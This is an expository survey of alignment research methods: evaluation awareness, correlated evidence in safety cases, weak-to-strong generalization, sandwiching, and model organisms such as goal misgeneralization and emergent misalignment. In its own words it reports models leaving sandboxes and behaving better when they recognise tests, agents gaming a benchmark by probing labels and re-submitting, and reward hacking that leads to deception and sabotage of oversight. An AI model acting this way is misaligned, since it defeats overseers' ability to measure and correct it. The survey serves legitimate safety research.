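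Tests can understate how often a system misbehaves if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a system never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and its testers see it misbehave in 3.1% of scenarios. If it recognises half of the scenarios as tests, it misbehaves in 6.2% of the rest (3.1% / 0.5). If it recognises 90% of them, it misbehaves in 31% of the rest.

Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but left the sandbox at almost the same rate, so growing suspicion probably can't explain the whole fall from 39%. This holds only if how often a model voices suspicion reflects how often it recognises a test. A model might recognise a test without saying so, or mention that it may be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway.

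A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* applies this idea to the report Anthropic published with an earlier model. The critique argues that the company underestimated evaluation awareness, and that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It concludes that Anthropic's methods don't justify some of the company's confidence, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

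More realistic tests would help, but it is hard for people to judge how realistic a test seems to a model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the tested model can read the name. A person would probably avoid that mistake, but might not think to check for much subtler clues that models can also pick up on, such as traces of who wrote a text.

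### Many good results, one false assumption

Developers collect several kinds of evidence so that one kind of test can make up for weaknesses in another. Bowkis and colleagues focus on how people then combine that evidence. Their paper examines a plan to have AI agents take over more and more of alignment research, with each generation helping to assess the next. They argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent ever tries to sabotage it.

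Some tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, while fuzzy tasks have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define what a bus looks like, but anyone can check whether a picture contains one. The problem is with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where human judgement is also systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable model that developed without that intervention.

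Agents trained on human approval of their alignment research will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Those mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and there may be far too many papers to read carefully. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with failing to find a way to align the next system, in which case the developers would know they had failed, whereas undetected errors would leave them believing they had succeeded.

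These are reasons to expect AI-generated research to contain more hidden errors than human research, not measurements showing that it does. Human alignment researchers share assumptions and blind spots too. But the paper's point about combining evidence applies no matter who did the research, even when each study is sound on its own.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that ten papers could each present evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all might rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming. If the theory is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of looking safe in each study, while a safe model always looks safe. A scheming model would then seem to have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking safe in all ten.

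Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model looks safe in every study. Its chance of passing all ten is

0.8 × 1/1,024 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201.

| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if we ignore the shared theory | Chance of scheming if we allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 2.2% |

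After ten studies, someone who treats them as independent underestimates the danger by a factor of about 200. Another ten studies would make this person far more confident but barely change the correct estimate. Testing the theory itself would be better. If that reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 20% to 2%, the chance of scheming after the original ten studies would fall to about 0.2%.

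This example is easy because we know which assumption the studies share. In real research, nobody may have noticed a shared assumption. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, human reviewers may have the same biases, and whole fields may use the same methods. And if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed models couldn't do so would become unreliable at once.

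Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem on questions whose answers somebody already knows. For example, non-experts could judge work that experts can check, or agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Researchers could also plant errors in a set of papers and see which kinds of review find them. These experiments would show how often reviewers miss mistakes that somebody can recognise, but would reveal less about mistakes that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

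### What supports a current assessment

Developers already have to make this kind of judgement before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to the company's August risk report for the argument.

Anthropic's main behavioural proxy is an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score of any model to date. It also says that Anthropic had widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing "still has limits".

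The audit is only one part of the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into claims about what its models can do in secret, what unwanted tendencies they have, and whether its safeguards would catch them. The right-hand column below gives one way each claim could fail, based partly on limitations that Anthropic lists.

| Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | How it could be wrong |
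|---|---|---|
| Strong covert abilities | Unlikely | Models hide abilities, or abilities jump as models grow |
| Misalignment it knows about | Expected harm is low | A known tendency does more harm in a new setting |
| Severe misalignment that is present everywhere but unknown | Very unlikely | Models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
| Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts and is unknown | Expected harm is low | No test recreates the right context |
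| Safeguards against catastrophic harm | Likely to work against known and context-dependent misalignment, "somewhat likely" against the pervasive kind | Models are better at evading them than Anthropic believes |

This structure is better than relying on one test score. If the audit missed a bad tendency, the model might still lack the ability to act on it in secret, or monitoring might catch the attempt. But all three claims could fail for the same reason. A model with much stronger covert abilities than anyone realised could do well in the audit, hide those abilities and evade the monitors.

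The claim about pervasive misalignment has a similar weakness. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four considerations, each of which it rates as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment of those models. Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable to the extent that each could be wrong independently of the others. But if the tests can't detect a model that carefully hides its misalignment, they might have missed one among the earlier models too, and the good record of those models would then result from the same failure of detection.

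Using AI to check AI could add another shared assumption. The critique of the Opus 4.8 card points out that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement might partly reflect what they have in common. The same concern applies to Claude's review of the assessment in the August risk report. A reviewer from the same family can still find real mistakes, but its approval should count for less than approval from a reviewer with different training.

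The final rating remains a judgement, and two careful people could accept all the same audit scores but disagree about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk of its November models is low. But he describes the company's decisions about whether a slightly stronger model has crossed a risk threshold as "a function of vibes", though he thinks they are usually good ones. This is close to what Bowkis and colleagues mean by a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

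Risk ratings can change because of events outside the planned tests. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. By September, after the company had disclosed security incidents during its own evaluations, Opus 5.5 was rated "low", a higher level of risk, even though it had the best audit score so far. A model can reasonably receive both a better score and a higher risk rating, because an incident can show that earlier tests missed something, which makes a good score on similar tests weaker evidence of safety.

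Some of the evidence will also stop applying as models improve. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, based partly on its limited reliability on complex tasks. That is good evidence for a model that often makes mistakes, but developers can't use it for one that handles such tasks reliably.

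## Restating future problems as machine learning tasks

Researchers can study a smaller problem with the same structure as the future one instead of testing a dangerous system directly. This is the main reply to the claim that some alignment research has to wait for stronger AI. Researchers can do this with present systems that aren't dangerous, but they need a task those systems can attempt, a score that shows whether a method works, and some reason to expect the method to work in stronger systems too.

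### Methods that keep working

In a post on AI control preserved on Arbital, Christiano proposed looking for *scalable* methods, which keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. A researcher can check whether a method is scalable without having a stronger system, by imagining current techniques with faster computers or better training algorithms and asking whether the method relies on present systems being weak. For a system that learns from reward, the extreme case is one that always chooses the output with the highest reward.

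Christiano's reward button fails this check, because a better learner is also better at impressing or manipulating the person who holds the button. He adds that if the learner's own income depended on party planning, it would use all its skill to throw profitable parties. So as the learner improves, it gets better at serving its own ends faster than at serving the user's, and Christiano wanted to close this gap.

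The system in his second example fails in a less alarming way. To teach a computer to drive, engineers could record an expert's actions along with the car's sensor readings, train a model to predict what the expert would do, and have the car carry out the predicted actions. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that the car then drives acceptably. A human takes a few hundred milliseconds to react when the car in front brakes, and a perfect imitator copies that delay. At 108 km/h, a car travels 9 metres in 0.3 seconds. A system that learned directly to avoid crashes could brake sooner. Imitation doesn't lead the car to act against its passengers, but it falls behind other methods as AI improves, which gives developers a reason to replace it with something more capable and harder to control.

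A scalable method may still need some maintenance. Christiano would be happy with one that made future systems 1% harder to deploy. But he rules out a method that works only if someone later has a new insight.

The check is only as reliable as the guess about how AI will progress. Christiano's version assumes that learning from reward will remain the dominant approach and that nobody will get better at designing rewards. He called the first assumption plausible though unlikely and the second implausible, but used them to find problems worth studying. Developers still train language models partly by reward, so the first assumption has proved more accurate than he expected.

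He also considered experiments in which a weak AI agent stands in for humanity. The agent has a goal it can't easily communicate. Researchers design a much more powerful assistant, and a strategy for the weak agent, so that the weak agent achieves nearly as much as if it had the assistant's resources itself. This lets them study a large difference in ability before any AI has such an advantage over people.

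Christiano saw two dangers in this kind of analogy. First, some solutions would work only in the experiment. If the weak agent learns from a reward signal, it can pass that signal to the assistant, but people have no such signal. Second, the experiment might be hard for reasons unrelated to controlling AI, such as the need to build a weak agent that resembles a person. He thought there was a good chance that difficulties like these would make the approach unworkable. Even so, he suspected that analogies might be more promising than his own preferred approach. The two best-developed experiments described below are both analogies of this kind.

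### From expected problems to research tasks

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, turns problems they expected in highly capable systems into eight research topics. Taylor's MIRI talk matches the topics to the problems.

| Expected problem | Research topic |
|---|---|
| The overseer can't tell good work from bad | *Informed oversight:* train the system to hand in a report with its work, such as a list of the books a story borrows from |
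| New inputs differ from the training examples | *Ambiguity identification:* recognise when the examples don't settle the answer, and ask |
| Copying a human safely is hard | *Robust human imitation:* find conditions under which a second system can reliably tell the copy from the original |
| Fooling the sensors, or seizing the reward button, pays better than doing the task | *Environmental goals:* teach the system to want food in the room instead of a camera image of food |
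| Effective plans have drastic side effects | *Impact measures, mild optimisation* and *averting instrumental incentives:* penalise large effects, stop at a good enough plan, or remove the reasons to gain resources and deceive operators |
| Strange cases satisfy the letter of the goal | *Conservative concepts:* learn a narrow idea of a sandwich that leaves out toxic ones |

Taylor and colleagues also set a standard for solutions close to Christiano's. They reject any solution that depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a strategy it could find. The code that suspends an AI when it has a bad thought would fail this standard, because it works only until the AI learns what the code is for.

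Some of these restatements are much more complete than others. A student could already start work on ambiguity identification with a set of labelled pictures. Instrumental incentives are the problem most closely related to goal preservation and resistance to correction, but Taylor described the idea of studying them directly as "very underspecified". The problems that are easiest to turn into machine learning tasks tend to be those that depend least on a system having its own plans.

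### Knowing when to ask

Taylor and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with a parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, so it has learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask about that case.

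"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, treats this as a game.

1. The learner has a set of candidate rules, and one of them is the true rule. The learner doesn't know which.
2. An input arrives, such as a picture. The true rule gives it an answer between 0 and 1, for example the probability that a person would label the tank American.
3. The learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know". If its answer is wrong by more than a small margin ε, it loses the game.
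4. If it says "I don't know", it gets to see a person's label. Then the next input arrives.

The learner has to avoid losing and can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. It keeps every candidate that fits the labels so far, answers when the remaining candidates agree to within the margin, and asks when they don't.

In a simplified example with four candidate rules and no uncertainty in the labels, the training pictures show American tanks under cloud and Soviet tanks in sunshine. All four rules fit these pictures perfectly, but they disagree about the two missing combinations, American tanks in sunshine and Soviet tanks under cloud.

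| The tank is American if... | American tank in sunshine | Soviet tank under cloud |
|---|---|---|
| it is an American model | Yes | No |
| the picture is dark | No | Yes |
| both are true | No | No |
| either is true | Yes | Yes |

For a picture of an American tank in sunshine, two of the candidate rules output yes and two output no, so the learner asks a person for the label. The person labels the tank American, which eliminates the second and third rules. The remaining two rules give different outputs for a Soviet tank under cloud, so the learner asks again, and the answer eliminates the last rule in the table. Only the correct rule is left after these two questions, so the learner asks no more questions and makes no mistakes from then on.

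The learner asks only when candidates disagree, so in this simple version every label eliminates at least one of them. Starting with N candidates, it asks at most N − 1 questions and makes no mistakes. If the labels are partly random, a single label can't rule out a candidate, so the learner needs more labels and succeeds only with high probability. Efficient methods exist for small sets of candidates and for simple linear rules.

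This result is unusually strong because it doesn't require inputs after training to resemble the training inputs. Most methods for choosing which examples to ask about do require this resemblance, and their guarantees would fail if, say, the Soviets started disguising their tanks once the system was in use. A KWIK learner would keep its guarantee even if an enemy chose every picture, so it seems to offer protection against context changes.

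The protection depends on the true rule being among the candidates, which Taylor and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose the user wants to know which army is driving the tank, and the learner sees an American tank captured by Soviet soldiers. The learner's only remaining rule classifies it as American, so the learner gives that answer without signalling any doubt. Disagreement among candidates can reveal uncertainty about which of them is right, but the learner can't detect a mistake that they all share.

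Adding more candidates helps only up to a point, because nobody can list every rule a person might have in mind, and no efficient KWIK method was known for anything as complex as a neural network. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant that handles some cases where every candidate is wrong, but the number of questions it requires may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple linear rules.

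In her talk, Taylor described a weaker assumption that she was exploring at MIRI. Let f be a complete set of answers to all possible inputs, P(f) the probability that an ideally informed system would give it, and Q(f) the probability that the real system gives it. The assumption is that for some number k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

If k is 100, an f that deserves a probability of 0.5 must get at least 0.005. The system may be badly wrong at first, but it has not ruled out the truth, so evidence can still correct it. She reported early results suggesting that a system could avoid catastrophic behaviour in some simple settings under this assumption.

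KWIK learning also leaves out any incentive to avoid asking questions, which matters for stronger systems. The learner asks because its designers programmed it to, and it has no goal that asking could put at risk. The concealing systems in the theory do have such a goal, and they stay quiet because they expect the answer to be a correction.

### Supervising a model that knows more

In 2021, a more direct kind of experiment became possible because models contained more knowledge than many of their users had. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt the way a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people could get the model's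 best advice when they couldn't recognise that advice themselves.

Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, which have no exact signal of success to train on. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go better than any human, but it would not qualify because the rules determine exactly who has won, so nobody has to judge its moves to train it.

Her proposal became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman and colleagues describe the research as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust a model more capable than they are, without help from experts, until they believe it is reliable. In the outer loop, experts check whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers improve the method and start again. The aim is a method that makes the inner loop succeed the first time, since nobody will have the expertise to check a broadly superhuman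 system.

Some commenters under Cotra's post thought the task might be too easy, because researchers could train GPT-3 on expert medical advice. Cotra agreed that experts, and any data from them, had to stay out of the training. Another commenter thought the task was a very old problem that nobody had solved well. For example, when a business owner who doesn't know the law hires a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, the contract usually comes out worse than one written by an owner who is also a lawyer. If that is right, a good result in a sandwiching experiment would be impressive, but there is less reason to expect one soon.

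In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a language model of 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. The MMLU questions come largely from practice exams in specialist subjects. The QuALITY questions are on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

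| Share of questions right | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning, to ask about each possible answer in a fresh conversation, and to demand quotations they could find in the story. These numbers are now out of date because far stronger models exist, but the design still works with any model whose ability falls between those of two groups of people.

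The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people counted for each set of questions. The researchers excluded a fifth person in each group whose unaided score (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) was higher than the model's. The design required the model to be more capable than the participants, but these exclusions also removed people whom the model might not have helped.

The participants' confidence is more worrying. On MMLU, it rose from an average of 54% without the model to 80% with it, slightly more than their accuracy justified. In 84 cases the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked. People overseeing a superhuman system would have to decide when to trust a strategy without seeing the answers,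 and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment removed this part of the problem.

### Weak models as teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the human supervisors with a weaker model, which makes experiments much faster and lets researchers choose the size of the difference in ability. They used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

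Each experiment has three steps.

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor, which then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. They train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do. This is the strong ceiling.

The student could learn to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model has probably already learned what it needs for the task in its general training. The supervisor would then only have to show it which task to do. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor.

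They measure this by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. The ratio can be misleading when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 61.5% and a ceiling of 62%, the PGR is also 0.75, although the student is only 1.5 points better than its supervisor.

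| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of models of increasing size, each teaching the next |
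| Predicting which answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, improved recovery by about 10–20% |

The third task is the most relevant to alignment. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then use its predictions to reward the main model. Ordinary training did worst on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback alone would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

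Whether the method works depends partly on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If 30% of its labels are wrong at random, the correct answer is still the most common label for every kind of question, and a student with enough examples will learn it. If the supervisor gets all the longest questions wrong, the student can learn to repeat those mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of mistakes with equally accurate supervisors, and the results varied widely. Larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, even though training pushed them to copy.

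The first disanalogy the paper lists is how easily a model can imitate its supervisor. A large model has had little practice at imitating a small one, but a superhuman model may be very good at predicting what people will say, because it has read a vast amount of human writing. It could then learn to give the answer a human supervisor would give, even when that answer is wrong. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by adding the supervisor's opinion to each question, so that the model could simply copy it. This removed only one favourable feature of the experiment, but most of the benefit disappeared. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with their improved method.

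The second disanalogy is that the students had probably seen people doing similar tasks during their general training. For example, questions like those in the science test are common on the internet. Superhuman knowledge won't appear in anything humans have written, so it may be harder to bring out. A smaller experiment with images was more reassuring. Its students had learned from pictures without labels before an older, weaker image classifier taught them to sort pictures into categories, and they still recovered about half of the gap.

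Another limitation is that the researchers' larger plan assumes a model fresh from its general training has no long-term goals and isn't pretending to be aligned. The student in these experiments may fail to show what it knows, but it doesn't withhold anything to protect a goal. Weak-to-strong generalization is therefore a good analogue for honest misunderstanding between a weak supervisor and a strong model, but a poor one for deliberate concealment.

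The score also depends on having correct answers, which the researchers need to calculate the strong ceiling. No one could supply those answers for a task that only a superhuman system can do.

### What later work has added

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a growing literature that followed, in which researchers have tried repeated rounds of labelling, combined several weak supervisors, and applied the idea to other tasks. Several groups have also proved limits on the student's error that resemble Pythagoras' theorem. These proofs assume that the models the student can become form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two models in the set is also in the set. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption in general.

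The method has made some progress on preferences, where it was weakest. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preferences and labelled the rest for models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The experiment covered online forums about subjects such as baking and philosophy. Another language model judged the trained models' answers against those of a baseline. It preferred the trained models' answers in 53.9% of cases when they had learned from human labels, 55.8% when they had learned from the small model's labels, and 56.6% when training also gave more weight to the labels the small model was confident about. The small model's labels did better than the human ones, but the differences may partly reflect the judge's biases.

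By April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had used AI agents to look for better methods, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

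There are good reasons to doubt that a PGR of 0.97 means the problem is solved. The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which the researchers admit essentially turned the test data into tuning data. The agents took advantage of this. One trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation. Agents also discovered that they could find the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. On programming questions, they ran the proposed programs to see which ones worked, bypassing both the weak teacher and the strong student. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and after they patched them, the agents found new ones.

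Wen and colleagues ran a fairer test by trying two of the ideas on mathematics and programming questions that the agents hadn't used in the main search. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the method. The best idea beat the human-tuned methods on both, while the other worked for mathematics but failed for programming. This is evidence that the agents had found more than tricks that only work on one dataset.

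The researchers also tried an idea in Anthropic's own training system with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. This idea had scored 0.78 and was not the top-scoring one. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

A calculation shows what may have gone wrong. The idea treats the weak teacher's label as evidence and combines it with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' theorem. Take a teacher that is right 70% of the time and says that answer A is better than answer B. If the strong model's own reading gives A only a 20% chance, the combined chance is

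(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%,

so the method overrules the teacher. But if the strong model has no clear opinion and gives A 50%, the combined chance is 70%, and the student simply learns the teacher's label. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the model's opinions were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for its opinion in too crude a way, since they had it choose A or B without any reasoning first. That may be so, but nobody has shown yet that a better way of asking would rescue the method.

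People did more in this work than propose research directions, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) described as the only meaningful human role. Proposing directions was important, since agents that received different starting directions improved faster than agents that didn't. But people also chose the problem, built the tests, noticed the cheating and checked whether the ideas transferred. Without the last two, they would have learned very little from a rising PGR.

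The later study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, with similar caveats. It checked for damage to the models' other abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and it didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. It also says that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Agents can now improve a score quickly once somebody has defined it, which makes it more important that the score measures the right thing.

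### Choosing an analogue for self-modification

An analogue task is a present-day experiment designed to share the structure of a problem expected in future systems. Burns and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid results that rest on assumptions that will stop being true, and list the assumptions and disanalogies that remain. They also recommend changing the set-up to see whether the result holds, as in the test that made copying effortless. Researchers should prefer techniques that would still work for stronger systems, and revise the task as they learn what those systems are like. A good solution will probably also be useful today, but choosing tasks mainly for that reason is a common mistake in this kind of research.

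Weak-to-strong generalization meets these standards fairly well, but it doesn't test self-modification. The plan behind it assumes that developers will have moderately superhuman models for long enough to solve alignment before such models cause recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system builds a better one.

Self-modification may not yet have an equally well-developed analogue task. The whisky and gold world has a clear score, but the agent's goal never changes. The experiment with language models that rewrite their own instructions came closer to the real problem, but it did not score whether the models kept their goals.

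One possible task would start with an agent whose goal the experimenters know. The agent would choose between changes to itself, some of which would make it more skilled but weaken its goal, and the experimenters would score the changed agent by the original goal. They could report the result in the same form as the performance gap recovered (PGR). If choosing for skill alone leads to a score of 40, the best available choice leads to 80, and the agent's choice leads to 70, the agent has recovered (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75 of the gap.

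Whether this is a good analogue depends largely on where the goal is stored. If it is a sentence in a file, the agent can copy it into its successor, as Christiano's weak agent could pass on its reward signal. The experiment would then have an easy solution that real systems lack because, as Salib argues, an AI's real goal is spread across weights that it can't interpret. Experimenters could train a goal into the weights instead, but then they couldn't be sure which goal the agent had learned, so they couldn't tell what the score measured. Weak-to-strong experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters know the correct answers.

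The number of changes matters too, because if the decay that Tětek and colleagues describe starts late, a trial with ten generations might miss it. The agent's foresight also matters, because a stronger agent might foresee and avoid a change that would ruin a weaker agent's goal. It would be best to run the task with full, partial and no information about what each change would do, and compare the results. Giving the agent full information every time would remove much of the difficulty. If slightly rewording the task reversed the results, they would be poor evidence about any future system.

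Hiding the goal file or instructing the agent not to touch it would fail Christiano's check, since both rely on the agent being unable or unwilling to get around them. Das and colleagues' method of comparing an updated agent with an unchanged copy would be more promising, and companies with self-updating assistants could use it now. However, it would still need a way to compare versions once they become too complicated for people to judge.

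Success is also harder to define for self-modification than for the weak-to-strong task, where a higher score is always better. A high score for preserving a goal is a bad result if the goal is wrong. A useful task would therefore have to measure both whether the agent preserves its goal when it changes itself and whether it lets its overseers change that goal, because an agent could get a perfect score on the first measure by resisting everyone who tries to change its goal.

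## Producing the failures on purpose in order to study them

If an alignment failure does not appear by itself, researchers can deliberately build an AI model that has it and study that model. They call this a model organism, the term biologists use for species such as fruit flies and mice, which are easier to study than people. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, proposed making this work a major new part of alignment research, because there was almost no strong evidence at the time about AI systems that trick the people training them. The plan was to produce each ingredient of a disaster separately and combine them later. For example, if a model didn't understand its own situation well enough to deceive anyone, researchers could explain the situation in its prompt.

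A model organism can help to answer three questions, which need different evidence.

- **Is the failure possible?** One example is enough, however artificial.
- **Can ordinary training cause it?** The training has to resemble what developers really do.
- **Does a method detect or remove it?** Researchers have to know that the flaw is there, and they usually know because they planted it.

The post suggested measuring how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic help a model needs to show it. One commenter objected that the proposed experiments involved a lot of "spoonfeeding", and that what matters is what a model does without any. Another replied that the amount of help needed is itself informative, since ordinary training could probably produce by accident a flaw that takes very little extra training to produce on purpose.

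Biologists can compare a mouse with a human, but Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) point out in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that alignment researchers don't know what dangerous future models will look like. Golechha and colleagues suggest choosing model organisms whose flaw arises in a way that could plausibly happen during real training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

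In an early example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it somewhere else, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

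They called this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable in new conditions but gets a low reward, because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. Producing this failure requires training levels varied enough to teach real skill, and a proxy that coincides with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points, but "get the coin" and "go right" scored the same in every training level.

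In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out a few unclear ones. Both choices fit the training, so nobody could have worked out from the reward alone which goal the agent had learned.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level. The failure was harder to fix in a maze with cheese in the top right corner, where the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large area around it in training.

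These experiments show that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal without anyone planting it, although the researchers did arrange the levels so that the two goals would coincide. The remedy is harder to apply to more capable systems, because developers need to know what to vary and be able to vary it safely. Suppose a system's goal differs from the intended one only in situations where it could overpower its overseers. The equivalent of moving the coin would be giving the system that power in 2% of its training. Developers could simulate such situations, but a capable system might recognise the simulation, whereas the CoinRun agent had no concept of being in training.

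### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't occur after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The result with educational material suggests that the security holes alone were not enough to cause the effect, and that it also mattered whether the answers looked like an attempt to harm the user.

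Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

| Further training | Effect |
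|---|---|
| Insecure code or wrong advice, written by a model | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code or correct advice | None |
| Rewards for wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| Data written by people | Broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned already |
| Reward hacking on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

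A reward is a single number per answer, so it carries far less information than thousands of written examples. If rewards are still enough to make a model misbehave, the model probably already has a pattern of bad behaviour that training can switch on.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, picked out the 1,000 features (of 2.1 million) whose activity had increased most, and strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten strongly affected misalignment. Strengthening one of these, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

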